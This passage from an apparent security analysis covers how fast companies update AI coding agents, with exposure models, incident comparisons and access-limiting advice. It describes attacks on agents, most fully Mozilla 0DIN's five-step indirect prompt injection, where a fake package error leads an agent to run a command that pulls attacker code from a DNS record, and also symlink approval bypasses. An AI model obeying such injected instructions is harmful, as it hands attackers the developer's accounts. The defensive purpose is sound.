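| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
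| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

If a fix had been available for each flaw on the day it became public, a company that installs fixes within a day would have fixed at most 379 of these flaws before the first known attack, and one that takes a month would have fixed about 304. Cutting the response time from a month to a day would therefore have helped with about 75 flaws, roughly half as many as cutting it from a year to a month.

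VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days barely changed. VulnCheck counted about 200, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack, which is often cited as evidence that attackers have become much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* takes the negative mean as a sign that exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists. However, a few attacks that begin months before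 a patch can pull the mean below zero even if most begin after it. AI also can't explain most of the drop. As Lbath and colleagues point out, the mean had already fallen to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

Demonstrations provide better evidence for the claim about hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, working from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Attackers could presumably do the same, but public exploit code has not been appearing sooner. In 2026 it appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

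The large rise in disclosures hasn't led to a matching rise in attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied US companies that had early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

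Lbath and colleagues see two possible explanations for the steady intervals. Defenders may have kept pace as flaws became more numerous and more severe, or attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The second possibility is especially worrying for coding agents, because the catalogues cover attacks on servers much better than attacks on laptops. Servers can come under attack within days. Attackers created administrator tokens in JFrog Artifactory, a store for software packages, days after its patch, according to Pixee's *It Escaped Three Times* (2026). For coding agents, a median of 2 to 5 days is best treated as a warning of what attackers can do, since nobody has measured how soon they attack agents.

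### How many known flaws are open at once

Suppose that λ flaws in a company's agents become public each year, and that each stays open for L days, until the company installs the fix. Together the flaws are open for λL days a year, so on average λL/365 of them are open at any moment. If they become public on random, independent dates, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is open is exp(−λL/365). The share of time with at least one open flaw is therefore

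1 − exp(−λL/365).

The table uses λ = 30 public flaws a year, as in the earlier calculation for a hold. That rate is plausible for a company that runs two or three agents.

| Response time | Average number open | Time with at least one open | Same, if flaws come in batches of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.08 | 8% | 2% |
| 30 days | 2.5 | 92% | 39% |
| 90 days | 7.4 | Over 99% | 77% |

The last column is there because disclosures tend to cluster. Of the 14 Claude Code advisories with known dates, Anthropic published seven on two days in February 2026, and Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven agents in a single post. If the 30 flaws arrive in six batches of five, the average number open stays the same, but the company spends less time exposed because the five flaws in each batch are open at the same time, which gives an attacker five to choose from.

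The formula also assumes the same L for every machine, which is unrealistic. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half of 8.4 million vulnerable hosts, and manual updates took 41 days. If nine laptops in ten update within a day and the other takes 180 days, the average is about 19 days. An attacker may need only that one slow laptop, so a company should track its slowest machines as well as the average.

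L starts when a flaw becomes public, often well after the fix comes out. A team that installed every release within a day would have had an L of zero for all 14 Claude Code flaws with known dates, because each fix came out more than a day before the flaw became public.

A team that upgrades every three months also does better than the 90-day row suggests. Some fixes come out shortly before an upgrade date, and for others, part of the wait passes before the flaw is announced. With the same 14 lags and fixes released on random dates, the average L is about 17 days. At 30 flaws a year, the team would have an average of 1.4 known flaws open, and at least one open about 55% of the time. The formula would give 75%, but each upgrade closes all the open flaws together, which leaves longer stretches with none. Each fix would also be available for an average of 29 days before it was either announced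 or installed, and an attacker who compared releases during that time could find the flaw.

An open flaw does no harm unless someone exploits it. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the number of newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of the number of CVEs. If the same ratio held for coding agents, attackers would exploit one of the company's flaws about every two and a half years. A company with a 90-day response time would have an exploited flaw open about 10% of the time, and a company with a one-day response time about 0.1%. The rate for coding agents could be lower, since an attacker has to get the agent to read hostile content, or higher, since few sensors cover laptops and attacks there may go undetected.

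### Three teams and three incidents

Three invented teams handle updates differently. The automatic team leaves all automatic updates on. The one-day team downloads each release, holds its own copy for a day, and then installs that copy on every machine. The quarterly team turns automatic updates off and installs the newest versions on the first day of January, April, July and October.

| Incident in 2026 | Automatic team | One-day team | Quarterly team |
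|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, public on 17 September | Fixed on 16 June | Fixed on 17 June | Fixed on 1 July |
| Plugin4Shell in GitHub Copilot | No fix | No fix | No fix |
| GhostApproval in Cursor, CVE announced on 5 June | Fixed on 2 April | Fixed on 3 April | Fixed on 1 July |
| GhostApproval in Windsurf and Augment, public on 8 July | No fix at publication | No fix at publication | No fix at publication |
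| Tampered Claude Code extension, 29 October | Possibly installed | Not installed | Not installed |

Only the automatic team could have installed the tampered extension. In the worst case, it would have had to rebuild machines and replace every credential those machines could reach. The one-day team would still have been holding back its copy when Cursor removed the extension after about 11 hours.

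The quarterly team was lucky that its upgrade date was not 29 October, when it could have installed the extension on every machine in the company. It was unlucky with Cursor, because version 3.0 came out one day after the team's April upgrade, so it ran a vulnerable editor for 26 days after Cursor announced the CVE. It probably suffered no harm, since The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) found no sign that GhostApproval had been used in real attacks.

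Anthropic released the fix for Plugin4Shell in Claude Code 93 days before publication, so all three teams already had it by then, as would any team that updates quarterly. Before they updated, the automatic team's agents would have installed a swapped plugin in the background. The other two teams would have delayed the installation but could not have detected the swap.

Long lags between fix and disclosure make quarterly upgrades look safer in this table than they are. The Hugging Face flaw, CVE-2026-54316, became public on 17 June, only 13 days after its fix, and a lab for reproducing it appeared the next day. The quarterly team would have kept the vulnerable version until 1 July, which is a serious exposure in a pipeline that reads strangers' issues.

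The one-day hold worked best of the three policies in these three incidents. The team using it avoided the malicious release and applied the available fixes one day after the automatic team. Three incidents aren't a representative sample, but the earlier break-even calculation also supported a short hold.

### Attacks that a faster update would not stop

Users of Windsurf and Augment had no fix to install when Wiz published GhostApproval. The Hacker News advised them not to use either product on repositories they didn't trust. That advice would have protected a team that followed it on the first day, whatever its update policy.

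An attacker may independently find a privately reported flaw during the months before it is fixed. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. The rate may be much higher for flaws in coding agents. Two researchers independently found the setting that let Copilot approve its own commands, and Noma Security reported a Claude Desktop flaw to Anthropic one day after Forever Security did.

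A vendor that considers the reported behaviour intended may never release a fix. In November 2026, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) reported a security researcher's claim that the approval window in version 2.1.322 of Claude Code's VS Code extension still hides where a symlink leads. According to the researcher, Anthropic closed the report as informational and strengthened only the command-line version. If that is right, the minimum of 2.1.173 given earlier for GhostApproval protects only terminal users, and a developer with the newest extension still can't rely on the file name in the approval window. Listing a repository's symlinks before opening it works as a precaution with both the extension and the command-line version.

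Some attacks begin before the flaw is publicly known. These account for much of the 23% in VulnCheck's table, and even a team that responds within minutes of the advisory is too late to prevent them. They can also continue after discovery. Mosk cites Jibunoh and colleagues, who found that the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after such an attack is detected.

**Weaknesses in the model.** Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, demonstrated an attack on agents such as Claude Code that needs no flaw in the harness. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) gives the steps:

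1. A repository's README contains ordinary setup instructions, including the installation of a Python package.
2. The package fails on first use, and its error message tells the user to run an initialisation command.
3. The agent treats this as a routine error and runs the command.
4. The command starts a script, which looks up a DNS record (normally used to find a server's address) that the attacker controls, and runs the text in the record.
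5. That text opens a connection through which the attacker can use the developer's account.

The malicious text is never in the repository, so a code review or scanner would not find it there. The attacker can also change it at any time. A newer model might recognise the trick more often, but no release notes will list it as fixed. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. In this case, the agent would have to follow the script to the DNS record before running it.

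A sandbox that allows connections only to approved servers should block step 5. But if the sandbox still permits ordinary DNS lookups, the attacker's text can arrive and run inside it, where it could delete or alter project files even if it couldn't contact the attacker's server.

### What a rule written in one day is worth

Suppose a flaw becomes public and the fix takes 100 days. A detection rule that blocks a share r of attacks from day d reduces the exposure to the equivalent of

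d + (1 − r)(100 − d)

unprotected days. This assumes that attacks are equally likely on each day.

| Rule | Equivalent unprotected days |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Ready after 1 day, blocks 60% | 41 |
| Ready after 30 days, blocks 90% | 37 |
| Ready after 1 day, blocks 90% | 11 |

A mediocre rule on the first day is about as useful as a good one after a month. The best plan is to release the rough rule and keep improving it, provided it doesn't block much legitimate work. Releasing early helps more if attackers are most active soon after an attack's publication. But the rule may block fewer attacks if attackers study it, especially if it looks for the wording of an example attack instead of what the attack does.

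A Windsurf user could have written a useful detection rule for GhostApproval on the day it was published. Wiz says its own product raises an alarm when Git creates a symlink to a sensitive file, which happens when the developer clones the repository, and again when anything writes to `authorized_keys`. The first alarm is more useful for Windsurf users because Windsurf changes the file before showing them any buttons. If only the second alarm goes off, the attacker's key is already in place and the developer has to remove it quickly.

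From 17 September, Copilot users could also have checked daily for Plugin4Shell by comparing each plugin's installed commit with its pin. This check doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, and it should catch every substitution still on disk. It would not prevent the malicious code from running the first time. To prevent that, a team would have to compare the commits before the agent loads the plugin, or use only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes.

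Adding a detection rule quickly helps much less if nobody responds to its overnight alarms until morning. The team still discovers the attack sooner, but by then the attacker has had hours to use whatever the agent could access.

### When limiting access is worth more than speed

Elastic examined 27 confirmed cases in which malware had stolen logins and found that attackers used the logins an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. A company that replaced every stolen login within a day would still have been far too slow. Even a token that expires after an hour would have been valid at eight minutes, so what a token permits matters more than how soon it expires.

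The same review describes wfx-loot, a campaign in which an attacker has used stolen GitHub credentials since 10 November to add a secret-stealing program to tens of thousands of repositories. The program ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent pipeline secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker. Updating the coding agent quickly would not have protected these projects, because the attacker already had permission to change their code. Keeping cloud credentials out of the pipelines would have prevented the attacker from getting them this way.

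Limiting an agent's access can prevent more damage than updating it faster. Let s be the share of a company's expected damage that comes from flaws with an available fix, and c the share that depends on access the agent doesn't need. Immediate updates would remove at most s, while taking away the unnecessary access would remove c, whatever the kind of attack. If c is larger than s, the company should limit access first. For example, if s is 40% and c is 70%, immediate updates leave at least 60% of the damage, and tighter access leaves 30%. Doing both leaves at least 18% if the two shares are independent.

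Nobody has measured s or c for coding agents, but it is often clear which is larger:

- **A pipeline that reads issues from strangers** has a high c if it holds a publishing token or a cloud key. Its owner should remove those before doing anything else, since a new bypass may appear soon after each fix.
- **A product with no fix**, such as Copilot for Plugin4Shell, has an s of zero for that flaw. Only limits and detection rules can help.
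- **A laptop that really needs its credentials** has a lower c. The June 2025 flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions let any website read the developer's files, and the remedy there was to install the fix and restart the editor.

Restricting network access has the same advantage, but stolen data can still leave through a service the agent has to use. In a lab test described in the same review, Darktrace used Anthropic's Claude platform to control Claude Code remotely and extract a 1 GB file. Network rules that let the agent contact Anthropic might have allowed this too. A separate API key for each agent, with a spending limit and no access to other teams' files, would restrict what an attacker could do with a stolen key.

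The published evidence for these measures is uneven. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for automatic updates as moderate. They rate the evidence for least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs) as weak, because practitioners recommend it but nobody has measured the outcome. HarnessSecurity-Bench provides more direct evidence from tests on coding agents. Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks in those tests, but it also blocked many tasks that needed the network. The study included no comparable test of removing credentials. The argument for removing them is that an attacker can't steal a key that isn't there. A company can check whether this breaks anything by trying it on one pipeline in an afternoon.
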